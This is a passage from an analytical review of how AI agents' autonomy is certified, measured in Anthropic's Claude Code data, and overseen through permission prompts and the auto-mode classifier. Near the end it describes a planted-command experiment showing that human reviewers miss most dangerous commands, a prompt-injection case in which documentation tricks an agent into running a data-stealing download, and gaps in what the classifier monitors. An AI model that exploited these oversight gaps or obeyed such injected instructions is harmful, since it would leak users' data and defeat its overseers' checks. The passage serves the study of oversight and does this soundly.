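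The opposite mistake would be more dangerous. If a developer put model A into a product with no plans, no permission prompts and no way to interrupt the agent, the assisted evaluation would still place it at level 3, because it needed advice to pass. A shop that saw "level 3" on a certificate would expect an agent that consults the programmer, but it would get one that fails on 45 per cent of bugs and never asks her anything. The evaluation alone wouldn't reveal this, but the certifying body ought to notice it from the autonomy case, which has to include proof of how the agent interacts with its users.

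The result also depends on the pass mark, T, and on who the standby user is. If T were 65 per cent, model A's agent would move up to level 4, and at 50 per cent it would be at level 5. If T were 85 per cent, neither agent would keep the level shown in the table. An expert in payment systems would give better advice than a new employee, so the same agent might reach level 3 with the expert on standby but not with the new employee.

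Adding help one step at a time also assumes that help improves the result. Feng and colleagues themselves defend some level 5 agents on the grounds that a user could introduce errors the agent would have avoided. To save money, they suggest starting at the level where the tester expects the agent to be and adding involvement if it fails. If the agent works better alone, adding involvement would move the tester in the wrong direction.

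### What a test of design would record

Feng and colleagues say that an evaluation should measure the involvement an agent requests to succeed, but their procedure looks for the least involvement it needs. A cautious agent may request help it doesn't need, and an overconfident one may not request help it does need. A system's design can also require a person's approval when the agent neither needs nor requests it. Safin and Balta point out that organisations often choose low autonomy deliberately so that someone remains accountable. An intervention is therefore not always a sign of weakness in the agent.

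A tester could see the design more clearly by using tasks that both models complete easily alone. If an agent still stops before publishing a fix, difficulty isn't the reason. The tester would record each stop and whether the software enforced it or the model chose it. The tester would then leave one of the agent's requests unanswered, refuse another, edit the plan, and try to take over or switch the agent off, recording the agent's response each time. An agent that carries on after an unanswered request has more autonomy than one that waits, even if both fix every bug.

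Repeating this with another model behind the same interface would help separate the model's effects from the interface's. If both agents stop before publishing, the interface is probably responsible. If only one asks which of two fixes the programmer prefers, the difference comes from the model. A certificate should probably cover that difference too, since the certificate describes the whole agent.

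Several existing measures could contribute to such a test, although they combine design with capability. One is the human intervention rate, which Lassiter and Bent include among their safety metrics. It measures how often a supervisor has to approve, undo or otherwise correct an agent's actions. Two agents could each need ten interventions in 100 steps, one because it made ten mistakes that the supervisor had to correct, and the other because it made no mistakes but had to ask for approval ten times. The tester would therefore have to count corrections and required approvals separately.

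*Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (2025), a study of the barriers to using agents, proposes seven measures to supplement capability tests. Some mostly reflect the agent's design, such as how easily a user can revise its plan and how clearly it hands over sensitive steps like entering a password. Others largely reflect capability, such as how often the agent gets stuck or repeats an action that isn't working.

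Testers have begun to score how agents involve users separately from whether they succeed. *iPrefBench* (2026), a benchmark for phone-operating agents, has one score for completing the request as the user would want and another for asking only when necessary. An agent that buys a game controller without finding out which console the user owns may do badly on the first score. An agent that asks about every detail may buy the right controller but do badly on the second. The second score doesn't measure autonomy level, because it rewards good judgement about when to ask. The number and kind of questions an agent asks would be a more useful measure of autonomy than whether they were the right ones.

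### Inspecting the code

Testers can also examine an agent's software without running it. Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Measuring AI agent autonomy* on applications built with AutoGen, an open-source framework for making agents. They inspected the orchestration code, which passes information between the model, the tools and the user. This avoids the risk of running a potentially harmful agent, and it could be cheap enough to use on large numbers of agents.

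"Measuring AI Agent Autonomy" rates each application's autonomy as low, middle or high on five attributes. Two attributes cover the agent's possible impact: the actions it can take and the environment it works in. The other three cover oversight: how the software coordinates the agents, when it consults a person, and whether people can see what the system is doing. Many of the ratings depend on particular settings. For example, an AutoGen agent can be set to consult a person at every step (low autonomy), only when it is about to finish (middle), or never (high).

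Such a setting stays the same if the developer switches to a better model. In the invented example, code inspection would give the agents with models A and B the same rating for consulting the user, whereas the assisted evaluation puts them two levels apart. Code inspection therefore comes closer to measuring autonomy as a design decision. But the impact ratings measure something nearer to what Feng and colleagues call agency, so a certificate based on their levels would have to leave the impact ratings out.

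Three researchers rated ten applications, and seven of the ten got the highest autonomy rating for when the system consults a person. Their ratings agreed fairly well overall, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.64, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.65 for when the system consults a person, but only 0.47 for whether people can see what it is doing and 0.30 for the actions it can take. Those actions are difficult to determine from the code because developers can add their own tools or use other frameworks alongside AutoGen. Ten applications are too few to draw many conclusions from about agents in general.

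Even a clear autonomy setting can give the wrong idea of how much a person is involved. An AutoGen agent set to consult a person at every step may continue after a delay if its developer has also given it an automatic reply. A person may also be talking to one agent while several others work out of sight. Cihon and colleagues were unsure how to compare an agent that asks for approval only after trying several search tools with one that asks before every mouse click. Feng and colleagues accept code inspection as a preliminary check, but object that it doesn't capture how the user and agent interact.

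A certifying body could inspect the code to find the stops the software is supposed to enforce, then run the agent to check whether they work and what else it asks. The developer would have to share its code, which the certificate proposal doesn't require.

### Safety thresholds and the agent that needs one click

The assisted evaluation is more useful for measuring danger, which depends on how much help an agent needs. Feng and colleagues criticise the 2024 and early 2025 versions of Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's safety frameworks for basing some risk thresholds on whether a system can autonomously complete tasks such as AI research or earning its own revenue. In their example, an agent that needs only one click from its user to earn money would fall below such a threshold, despite posing nearly the same risk as one that needs no help.

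This agent would pass the assisted evaluation in the second round, when the user starts giving approvals. A company could then report how little help the agent needed instead of recording a failure. When the goal is revenue, for example, an agent that needs someone to confirm a payment is very different from one that needs an experienced trader to choose its investments, but a simple pass or fail puts both in the same category.

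The safety a required approval provides also depends on who gives it. If the user wants the agent to do something harmful, requiring the user's approval provides no protection. A bank employee who has to confirm an unusual transfer and has good reason to refuse is a much better safeguard. Feng and colleagues' criticism is therefore strongest when the person who approves the agent's actions is also the person who might misuse the agent.

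Unaided success may still deserve particular attention. A company can run thousands of copies of an agent that needs no help, but if each copy needs an approval every few minutes, the company also has to find people to give those approvals. Even if the risk from one copy is nearly the same in both cases, the risk from many copies is not. A sensible safety test would measure both how much help an agent needs and how easily someone could provide that help at scale.

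### Certificates since 2025

Researchers have adopted the five levels more readily than the certificates. Liu and colleagues include the levels in their risk framework, with stricter governance at higher levels, but organisations use the framework to assess their own agents. No certifying body appears to have issued the kind of certificate Feng and colleagues describe.

Some later certification proposals instead start with a chosen autonomy level and test whether the agent is good enough for it. *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) requires agents with more autonomy to pass more test scenarios and reach a higher pass mark. Under *Soei* (2026), a scheme for coding agents, an agent earns each level for a particular class of task by meeting test requirements. At the second level it can edit code without approval at each step, and at the fourth it can publish code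 within a policy that people have set. The agent automatically loses the level if a new model makes its results worse.

These schemes avoid the confusion in the assisted evaluation because the level is a decision about what to permit, while the tests measure capability. But passing the tests for a level doesn't prove that an agent will stay within it. Certifying that an agent will consult its user would still require testing whether it does.

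*From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) proposes that independent auditors issue agents something like a professional licence, which a platform would keep checking against records of the agent's work. The proposal does not yet have a formal procedure for renewing or revoking the licence, or formal rules for what the agent may do during a suspension.

Companies can buy independent assessments of AI products, but apparently not of their autonomy level. On 14 October 2026, the British Standards Institution (BSI) launched three schemes covering high-risk biometric systems, the performance of applications built on language models, and the management of risks in AI products. Biometric Update's *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management* does not describe any of them as grading how independently an agent acts. BSI cites research in which 67 per cent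 of business leaders said they would trust AI tools more if an outside organisation had validated them. This suggests some demand for certificates, though BSI sells such assessments.

The US standards agency NIST began work on voluntary guidelines for agents in February 2026. Mondaq's *NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative* reports that its early documents concentrate on security and on an agent's identity and authorisation. Certificates would probably need such standards, because a developer whose agent receives a certificate from an unfamiliar agent has to know that the certificate belongs to that agent. It is also unclear who would make developers take part. In November 2026, Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* reported that governments, standards bodies and independent evaluators had not settled how to divide responsibility or who could enforce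 the rules.

Critics have mostly objected to the levels rather than the certificates. Zheng and colleagues object that the five levels come with no method for assessing what an agent can do or the consequences of giving it a particular level. A certificate might show that an agent consults its user, but not whether consultation is enough for the job. They also warn that autonomy levels based on particular benchmarks or model capabilities will soon become outdated, and recommend defining them by observable behaviour and decision-making authority. This is a good reason not to use the assisted evaluation to assign levels, since a more skilled model would change the result even if the user kept the same authority.

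*Mind The Gap* (2026), a paper on the law of AI agents, rejects autonomy levels altogether. It criticises the EU's AI Act, NIST and Singapore's framework for treating autonomy as a matter of degree, and argues that it is a break between different kinds of system architecture. If so, rating autonomy from one to five would make very different systems look similar. But even among agents with the same architecture, some wait for approval before making a payment and others don't. A shop would still want to know which kind it was buying, and a certificate could state this without a number.

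## Has the autonomy that people give agents grown with experience?

People who use coding agents have probably given them more autonomy with experience, although it is hard to separate the effect of experience from the effects of better models, bigger tasks and new users. There is less evidence outside coding, and some of it suggests the opposite. Most of the detailed records come from Anthropic, which can see how customers use its products as well as which settings they are allowed.

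### Longer turns in Claude Code

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers millions of interactions from late 2025 and early 2026. Some came from Claude Code, where the researchers could follow whole sessions. The others came through Anthropic's public API, which companies use to build Claude into their own products. The researchers could see only individual tool calls in the API data, such as running a command or sending an email, and not the longer tasks they belonged to. They couldn't read the conversations for privacy reasons, so they had Claude classify them and checked its judgements against internal data where they could.

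Anthropic measured how long each turn in Claude Code lasted. A turn begins when Claude starts working and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. Between late September 2025 and early January 2026, the 99.9th percentile, a length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes. The median turn stayed around 45 seconds, ranging from 40 to 55. Nearly every percentile below the 99th was also fairly stable, which Anthropic attributes to the steady arrival of inexperienced users.

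The growth was therefore in a tiny share of turns. An ordinary bug fix took about as long in January as in October, while a few users were leaving the agent to work through their lunch break. Anthropic acknowledges that turn length is an imperfect measure of autonomy. A faster model, or an agent that divides the work among several helpers, finishes the same work in a shorter turn even if the user is no more involved.

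Among Anthropic's own staff, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. In an earlier study of its staff, Anthropic found that Claude Code completed around 20 actions before it needed human input, up from about 10 six months before.

### What experienced users do differently

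Anthropic also compared Claude Code users by how many sessions they had completed. Those with fewer than 50 let Claude run without manual approval in roughly 20 per cent of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in around 9 per cent of turns, compared with 5 per cent for people with about ten sessions.

Anthropic interprets this as a shift in oversight from approving each action, which leaves little need to interrupt, to letting Claude work and stepping in when something goes wrong. This is plausible, but both figures are averages for everyone with a given amount of experience, so some users might switch off approvals and walk away while others watch closely and interrupt often. If experienced users also give Claude longer jobs, each turn leaves more time for an interruption, and the interruption rate per turn could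 rise without anyone paying closer attention.

People also interrupt Claude for reasons other than correcting it. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, people most often stepped in to supply missing technical context or correct Claude (32 per cent). In another 17 per cent, they interrupted because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7 per cent they had enough help to continue by themselves.

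Another weakness of the comparison is that it covers only people who signed up after 19 September 2025. Anthropic published the study on 18 February 2026, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by then must have averaged about five a day. They are unlikely to be typical newcomers with more practice. They may have wanted an independent agent from the start, while many users who disliked working that way had stopped before their hundredth session. To isolate the effect of experience, the researchers would have to follow the same people from their first session to their 750th.

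### How often Claude stops to ask

Claude also limits its own autonomy by asking questions. On the most complex tasks, it asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and it stopped itself more often than people interrupted it.

| Why Claude stopped, in a sample of 500,000 turns | Share |
|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
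| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
| To request missing credentials or access | 12% |
| To get approval or confirmation before acting | 11% |

Anthropic trains Claude to ask questions when a task is ambiguous, and suggests that the pattern reflects some awareness by Claude of its own uncertainty. But Anthropic adds that Claude may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments, and that features such as Plan Mode, in which Claude proposes a plan before acting, may affect the count. The figures don't show whether Claude now asks more or less often than it used to, because they compare tasks of different difficulty, not earlier and later models.

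### Does smooth growth rule out better models?

The longest turns grew smoothly, without sharp jumps when Anthropic released new models. Anthropic argues that such jumps should appear if autonomy depended purely on capability, and concludes that other factors probably contributed. The period studied included at least one major release, Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025.

Several of those other causes have some support. For example, Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) estimated the value of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from what similar work would cost on a freelance marketplace. By this estimate, the average session's value rose by 27 per cent between October 2025 and April 2026. The prices are rough, but the rise suggests that people were giving Claude Code bigger jobs.

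| Explanation | How it would lengthen the longest turns | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Growing trust | People learn what Claude does well and leave it alone for longer | Auto-approval is more common among experienced users, who may have been more trusting to begin with |
| Harder tasks | A bigger job takes longer even if the user supervises it in the same way | The estimated value of the average session rose |
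| Product changes | New features make long jobs easier to run | Anthropic says it improves Claude Code daily |
| A changing user base | People who run long jobs become a larger share of users | The longest turns got somewhat shorter after mid-January, when the number of users was doubling |
| Gradual gains in capability | People take weeks to discover what a new model can do, so its effect builds slowly | Success on Anthropic's hardest internal tasks doubled between August and December |

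The last explanation weakens Anthropic's argument most. Users don't all switch to a new model on the day of its release, and those who do may need several projects before they trust it with a long one. A better model could therefore cause much of the growth and still produce a smooth curve. The chart also shows a seven-day average, which could blur a small jump but is too short to hide a large one.

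Not all outside readers see the curve as smooth. The newsletter Latent Space describes a dip as the number of users doubled, then a rebound with the release of Claude Opus 4.6 in February. The timing could be a coincidence, since people were also settling back into work after the holidays. Still, it is some evidence against an argument that relies on releases making no visible difference.

Anthropic's cautious claim that capability isn't the only cause is almost certainly true, but the smooth curve doesn't show how much of the growth capability explains. It would be more informative to compare people who kept using an older model after a new one came out with everyone else. If their longest turns grew just as fast, better models could hardly be the main reason for the growth.

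### The deployment overhang

Anthropic argues that there is a significant "deployment overhang", meaning that models could handle more autonomy than they exercise in practice. If so, people could give today's agents more freedom, and capability would be a poor guide to how independently agents act.

Anthropic staff intervened less over time and got better results, but the models also improved during those months, which weakens the evidence for an overhang of unused capability. The employees may have been responding to a more capable agent instead of using more of what the old one could already do. To demonstrate an overhang, researchers would need to show that the same model does equally well on the same kind of task with fewer interventions.

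The study also cites METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.5 succeeds half the time on software tasks that take a person nearly five hours, far longer than even the longest turns in Claude Code. Anthropic warns that the two aren't directly comparable, because METR measures how long a person needs, while turn length measures how long Claude runs. Claude may finish a five-hour human task in much less than an hour. METR also tests models without human help in a setting where failure has no consequences. A 50 per cent success rate would be too low to rely on when repairing a live payment system.

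Short turns don't necessarily mean that people are holding an agent back. Someone who asks Claude to rename a variable gets a turn of a few seconds because the job is small. Some overhang probably exists, since people give the same models very different amounts of freedom, but these measurements can't establish its size.

### Who makes the decisions

In its June study, Anthropic instead examined who decides what during a session. The study covered about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. For each session, Anthropic had a model list the meaningful decisions and attribute each one to the user or to Claude. The study distinguished planning decisions (what to do, which approach to take and what counted as finished) from execution decisions (such as which files to change, what code to write and which commands to run).

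On average, people made about 70 per cent of the planning decisions and 20 per cent of the execution decisions. In the payment-bug example, the programmer might decide that customers who paid twice should get refunds automatically, while Claude decides which function to rewrite. The averages cover the whole seven months, so they don't show whether this division of labour changed over time. They also count every decision equally, although a single choice about refunds could matter more than twenty choices about code.

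Claude took an average of about ten actions per user prompt. The average was about eight when users made more than 80 per cent of the execution decisions and about 16 when Claude made more than 80 per cent of the planning decisions.

People who knew more about the task got more work out of each prompt. A model rated every user's apparent expertise on a five-point scale. In a typical novice session, a prompt led to about five actions and 600 words of output, compared with 12 actions and 3,200 words in an expert session. The rating reflects knowledge of the task's subject, not familiarity with Claude, so an accountant who has never used Python can be rated an expert when she tells Claude exactly which rules a bookkeeping script must enforce.

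Much of this difference disappears between similar sessions. After Anthropic controlled for the type and value of the work, the month, the user's occupation and the model family, each step up the expertise scale was associated with 9 per cent more actions. That compounds to about 41 per cent more over the four steps from novice to expert, whereas in the raw figures experts set off more than twice as many actions as novices. The rating also depends partly on how precisely users phrase their instructions, which gives an agent more to work with, so the study may partly be measuring good prompting rather than expertise.

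Novices were the least likely to get long chains of work from a prompt, and they also gave up most often. Of the novice sessions that ran into trouble, 19 per cent failed without producing any code, against 5 to 7 per cent for everyone else. What looks like trust growing with experience may partly be people getting better at describing a job that an agent can finish.

The study excludes non-interactive use, such as scripts that start Claude automatically, although Anthropic says this makes up a substantial share of activity. Nobody is normally present to redirect Claude in those sessions, so leaving them out probably makes Claude Code look less autonomous than it is.

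### What developers say they would allow

Usage records show what people do but not why. In *You Shall Not Pass!*, Choudhuri, Bird and colleagues (2026) asked developers at Microsoft where they did and didn't want AI involved in their work over the next one to three years. They used the written answers of 448 people to work out the highest level of autonomy each person would accept for a given task, across a total of 1,535 combinations of person and task.

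Their scale has five levels. At the first, AI does nothing, and at the second it only makes suggestions. At the third it does the work, but a developer must approve the result before it takes effect. At the fourth it goes ahead unless the developer vetoes it, and at the fifth it acts with minimal human involvement. The median answer was the third level. Overall, 74 per cent of answers were at or below that level, 10 per cent were at the fourth and 16 per cent were at the fifth, so developers who were willing to stop requiring approval more often gave up the veto as well.

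In their answers, developers were more willing to hand over testing and other quality checks than coding, and less willing to hand over system design, planning, mentoring or communication. They also accepted less autonomy for tasks that they identified with. One participant enjoyed the challenge of programming and so didn't want AI to write all the code, a reason that more capable AI would not remove.

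Developers with more experience of AI tools accepted more autonomy, as did those more comfortable with risk. Years of software engineering experience made no detectable difference. The link with AI experience agrees with Anthropic's finding that auto-approval rises with use, but it has a similar weakness, because people who like to delegate may have used AI more.

The survey is also older than its 2026 publication date suggests. *You Shall Not Pass!* appears to use a subset of the responses from *To Copilot and Beyond* (2026), which surveyed 860 Microsoft developers in July 2025. Many participants would have had little experience of agents that run for half an hour, and some might now set different limits. The researchers also had to infer levels of autonomy from free text, using three language models, and checked a sample by hand, with very close agreement. But they dropped 412 people whose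 answers had too little detail to classify, and those people may hold weaker opinions about control.

In August and September 2026, Wu and colleagues asked 203 users of coding agents how much autonomy they currently gave the agents. For testing, 53 per cent chose one of the two highest levels of autonomy on a five-point scale, and 34 per cent did so for planning. The ranking of activities is similar to Microsoft's. Differences between developers explained 27.6 per cent of the variation in the ratings, compared with 2.1 per cent for differences between activities.

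People also differ widely in the Microsoft data. Choudhuri and colleagues' measures of tasks and personal traits explained about 7 per cent of the variation in accepted autonomy. Once their model allowed for each participant's general tendency to accept more or less autonomy, it explained 49 per cent. Two developers with the same agent and the same task may therefore give it very different amounts of freedom. This supports Feng and colleagues' view that autonomy isn't simply a consequence of what an agent can do, although in practice the choice seems to depend a lot on the individual's temperament.

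Comparing the two surveys doesn't show whether developers became more willing to delegate between 2025 and 2026. The scales differ, and Microsoft's developers described what they wanted. Wu and colleagues recruited volunteers who already used agents, a third of whom were freelance or independent developers.

### From collaboration to delegation outside coding

The Anthropic Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude, sorts conversations into automation and augmentation. In automation, people hand over a task with little further input. In augmentation, they learn something, work through successive drafts or have Claude check their work.

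For a while, people seemed to be moving steadily towards automation. eWeek's *Anthropic's AI Usage Study* reported that automation, in which users gave Claude a job and let it run, rose from 27 per cent of conversations in late 2024 to 39 per cent in August 2025, when it overtook augmentation for the first time. But Anthropic reported in January that augmentation had recovered to just over half of conversations on Claude.ai, its chat service, by November 2025. The newsletter The Business Engineer put augmentation at 53 per cent and automation at 44 per cent in February 2026.

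This reversal may reflect a change in where people delegate more than in how much they delegate. Anthropic (2026) reports in the March edition of the index that coding was moving from Claude.ai to the API, whose traffic includes Claude Code. If people use agents for the tasks they want to delegate, the conversations that remain on Claude.ai will look more collaborative, even if delegation is growing overall. The same edition reports that Claude.ai users gave Claude slightly more autonomy in February than in November, despite the rise in augmentation. The two measures evidently capture different things, since a person can exchange many messages with Claude and still leave most of the choices to it.

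The Business Engineer reports that chat users who had signed up at least six months earlier were 8.7 percentage points less likely than newer users to issue a task and take the result, and concludes that users become more collaborative with experience. Anthropic is more cautious, because early adopters differ from later ones and disappointed users have left. The same caution should apply to the rise in auto-approval among experienced Claude Code users. Experience could still explain both patterns, if people learn to give whole jobs to an agent and to use chat for work they want to think through themselves.

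Businesses building on the API delegate more than people in chat. Semafor's *Anthropic report shows scale of AI threat to jobs* (September 2025) reported that three-quarters of companies using Claude gave it entire tasks. The March edition of Anthropic's report then found that automation had fallen sharply in the API data. Claude Code's growing share of that traffic may explain part of the fall, because a programmer steers Claude more than an automatic billing system does. Meanwhile, two kinds of automated work at least doubled their share of API traffic in three months. One was sales work, such as researching customers and drafting emails to them, and the other was monitoring markets and proposing trades.

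Autonomy on the API varies widely between uses. For its February study, Anthropic had Claude rate the independence of nearly a million tool calls from 1 to 10. Groups of calls that traded cryptocurrency for profit averaged 7.7, those that sent meeting reminders averaged 7.6, and those that retrieved patients' medical records averaged 3.2. Anthropic couldn't tell whether the cryptocurrency trades were real. Software engineering made up nearly half of all the calls, and no other field accounted for more than a few per cent, so the study gives only preliminary evidence about agents in other occupations.

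It also found some human involvement in 87 per cent of tool calls on the simplest tasks but 67 per cent on the most complex. Both figures are probably too high, since Claude sometimes reported human involvement where there was none. The difference suggests that people supervise individual steps less when a job has many of them. If so, agents would exercise more autonomy as they take on longer work, even if users trusted them no more than before.

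The product people use also affects how much they delegate. In the June edition of the index, Anthropic (2026) compared Claude Code with chat and Cowork on a five-point scale of autonomy across 31 kinds of output, including documents, presentations and code. Claude had more autonomy in Claude Code for 26 of them, and the average difference was 0.37 points. About two-thirds of this difference came from people delegating more when they asked for the same kind of output. For example, the median conversation that produced a blog post or article took 13 rounds of back-and-forth in chat and Cowork, but a single prompt in Claude Code.

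A gap of 0.26 points remained among conversations that all used Anthropic's mid-range Sonnet models, so a better model isn't the whole explanation. Anthropic concludes that the product probably matters more than the model. The gap is some of the best evidence from ordinary use that autonomy can vary while capability stays roughly the same. But people chose which product to open, and someone who goes to Claude Code for a blog post may already have decided to leave the writing to it. Randomly assigning similar users to one product or the other would show how much the product itself matters.

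Delegation to agents may have grown fastest at Anthropic itself. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026, the agents employees directed worked six times as many hours as the employees did. Wilmers and colleagues estimate that even non-technical staff would need half their working week to read everything their agents wrote. Mint's *Anthropic Reveals How Claude Leads 26% Of Its R&D Work* reports that the share of AI research and development led by Claude, under supervision, rose from less than 1 per cent in February to 26 per cent in August.

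Hours are a poor measure of autonomy, though. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*, citing the same employment study, reports that agents spend around 80 per cent of their session time waiting for human input, so a long session can involve little independent work. Anthropic's employees also build and sell these systems, so other companies may not follow the same path.

### Auto-approval after the default changed

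Anthropic's February analysis will be hard to repeat on later data because Anthropic made auto mode the default for many Claude Code users in August 2026. Before then, people had to opt out of approving actions one by one, so the auto-approval rate was a rough record of their choices. Even then, the rate could rise without any change in trust. A programmer who disliked the prompts from her first day but only discovered how to turn them off in her sixtieth session would appear to give the agent more autonomy with experience.

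Under the new default, a user who has never opened the settings can start in auto mode from her first session. Researchers who counted her as having chosen automatic approval would mistake Anthropic's decision for hers. The difference between new and experienced users could shrink or even reverse, because newcomers would start with a high rate of automatic approval and some experienced users would switch to approving actions by hand. Auto mode also uses a classifier, so it differs from the full auto-approval that Anthropic measured in February.

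Auto mode would also raise interruption rates, even if users were equally vigilant. A user in Manual mode can stop a bad command by refusing it, but in auto mode she has to interrupt the agent.

How often people deliberately change the default would be a better measure of what they want. Researchers could count how many new users switch to Manual mode, how many turn off checks altogether, and how soon they do so. They could also compare Team plans, which got the default first, with Enterprise plans. If new users on both plans had behaved alike before August and then diverged, the difference would be a reasonable estimate of the effect of the default alone.

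## Does approving each action keep a person in control?

A programmer who keeps Claude Code in Manual mode can refuse almost any command before it runs, so the agent's granted autonomy is low. Its exercised autonomy depends on whether she would notice a command she should refuse. Evidence from 2026 suggests she often wouldn't, at least when the command is one of dozens. But the most striking figures come from Anthropic, which was explaining why it no longer wanted to ask most users for approval.

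### How often people refuse

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reported that users accept 93 per cent of permission prompts. In August, Anthropic reported 97 per cent and concluded that many users click through by reflex. It didn't explain how it calculated either figure, so the rise may not mean that users became less careful.

Careful reviewers would also approve nearly every request if nearly every request were harmless. Suppose the agent fixing the payment bug asks permission 100 times, and 97 of the requests are to run tests or search log files. A programmer who read every word would still approve those 97. To find out whether reviewers are paying attention, we need to know how often they refuse the requests they should refuse.

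Users reject 39 per cent of the plans Claude proposes for approval, compared with 3 per cent of individual actions. But a plan gives them more to disagree with. A programmer might reject one because it refunds customers automatically and she would rather email them first, and then reject two more versions before she is satisfied. She is unlikely to have a view on whether the agent should list the files in a folder. The higher rejection rate shows that people engage with plans, but not that they would spot a dangerous step in one.

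People's own accounts suggest that many don't read permission requests closely. Of the 107 practitioners who answered Salerno and colleagues' questions on the subject, 47.7 per cent said they read requests carefully and 33.6 per cent said they skim them. Some look at only one part, such as the file name (31.8 per cent) or the command or title (25.2 per cent). One interviewee complained that having to click something every ten seconds defeats the purpose of a tool meant to save time.

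### The planted command

Anthropic tested people's attention more directly in an experiment with 1,053 paid testers hired through a research vendor. The testers worked on coding tasks in an environment built for the study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not what for. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Nothing dangerous ran, whatever the tester chose.

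The testers refused the command in 143 cases, or 13.6 per cent, while auto mode's classifier blocked it in 937, or 89 per cent. Anthropic also reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester approved and allowed only six that a tester refused. The other figures in this table can be calculated from these.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
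| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

A cautious company might want both the classifier and a person to allow each command before it runs. In this experiment, the two together would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6 per cent, compared with 89.0 per cent for the classifier alone. The person would have to answer every prompt to add about 0.6 percentage points.

The classifier missed only 116 dangerous commands. People caught about 5 per cent of those, compared with about 15 per cent of the ones the classifier blocked. The same features may have made commands hard for both the classifier and people to recognise, although people caught only six of the missed commands, which is too few to be sure. A second reviewer is most useful when it makes different mistakes from the first. Someone who had refused 60 per cent of the commands the classifier missed would have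 raised the combined catch rate by nearly seven percentage points.

Testers also refused fewer dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17 per cent early on to about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate did not change with session length. Claude Code users refuse about 3 per cent of all permission requests, so testers late in a session were hardly more likely to refuse a dangerous command than ordinary users are to refuse any request. The two groups are different people, but the similar rates suggest that by then the testers were barely distinguishing dangerous commands from others.

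Fatigue may not explain the whole decline. Testers who click quickly probably reach their fiftieth prompt sooner, so careless testers may be overrepresented among the late cases. Anthropic doesn't say whether it chose the moment of the swap at random.

### How far the result carries over

Anthropic published the experiment in the article announcing that auto mode would become the default, so it had an interest in human reviewers doing badly. It also didn't list the commands it had planted. The gap between 13.6 and 89 per cent is too large for a few badly chosen commands to explain, but no outside group appears to have repeated the experiment.

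The testers also had nothing of their own to lose. A programmer at an online shop might look harder at a command that could erase her customers' payment records, and she would recognise the database's name. But the testers had some reasons to be more careful than she is, because they knew someone was assessing them and they weren't rushing to finish a repair. How much they understood about the commands is unclear. Anthropic calls them professional testers in its text but developers in the chart caption.

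The experiment counted only missed commands, so a reviewer who refused everything would have caught all 1,053. In Anthropic's March test, however, the classifier wrongly blocked only 0.4 per cent of harmless actions, based on a sample of 10,000 actions from the company's own employees. That test used an earlier version of the classifier, and Anthropic's staff may use Claude Code differently from its customers, but the low figure makes it unlikely that the classifier did well just by blocking actions indiscriminately.

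People did much better in Yan's simulated day, where those asked to approve each action blocked about 60 per cent of the overreach. Seven of their 18 decisions involved overreach, whereas Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command in a whole session. Yan's prompts also described each action in plain language, including the amount of money or the message's recipient. Participants could see that the assistant wanted to buy a $25 lounge pass, but a programmer may have to work out what a line of code would delete. Even so, 12 of the 34 people in this group let the assistant permanently delete an old work timesheet, and 12 let it read private messages.

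The two experiments are compatible. People seem able to judge a short series of actions that they understand and that are often questionable, whereas a coding agent sends them a long series of technical requests that are nearly always fine.

### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also studied real use of Claude Code in May and June 2026, using data from accounts whose owners had allowed it. It took sessions that its safety system had flagged for review, and a model rated each one for how much harm the agent had done and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Deleting rows from a company's live database, for example, scored 7 out of 10 for harm. Among flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3 per cent contained an action that scored 7 or higher and that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 per cent in auto mode. Manual approval had the higher rate at every level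 of severity that Anthropic tested.

These are shares of flagged sessions, and Anthropic doesn't report how often it flags sessions in each mode. Suppose, for illustration, that people ran 100,000 sessions of each, and the safety system flagged 1,000 of the manual ones and 3,000 of those in auto mode. Then 63 manual sessions and 72 auto mode sessions would have contained serious unrequested harm, and auto mode would look slightly worse. The true rates may favour auto mode, but we can't tell from the published percentages.

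The work in the two groups probably differed as well. Users had to opt in to auto mode at the time, and Anthropic advised them to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. If people followed this advice, the manual sessions would have included more work on live databases and more chances to damage one. Some of the harmful commands in manual sessions may also have run without a prompt, because many users had written broad rules that let commands run without approval. The comparison is better evidence about manual approval as people set it up than about what happens when someone reads a request.

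### What the classifier misses

Willison (2026), a software developer who blogs about AI tools, accepts that asking people to click "OK" every few steps won't keep them safe. But he points out that 11 per cent of the dangerous commands still got past auto mode, and he wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims. He worries most about hidden instructions in material that the agent reads. For example, the documentation for third-party software might tell the agent to download files before running the tests, using a program that secretly steals data. Willison doesn't see how any version of auto mode could prevent this. A person would probably approve the download too, since it looks like ordinary preparation. He recommends running agents where they can't reach data or tools that could cause harm, which limits the damage whether a person or auto mode approves the command.

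*Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent stress test that used deliberately ambiguous requests, found that auto mode missed far more than Anthropic had reported, partly because it didn't monitor file edits. In the version Anthropic described in March, the agent could edit files inside the project folder without the classifier checking the edits, on the grounds that people could review them later.

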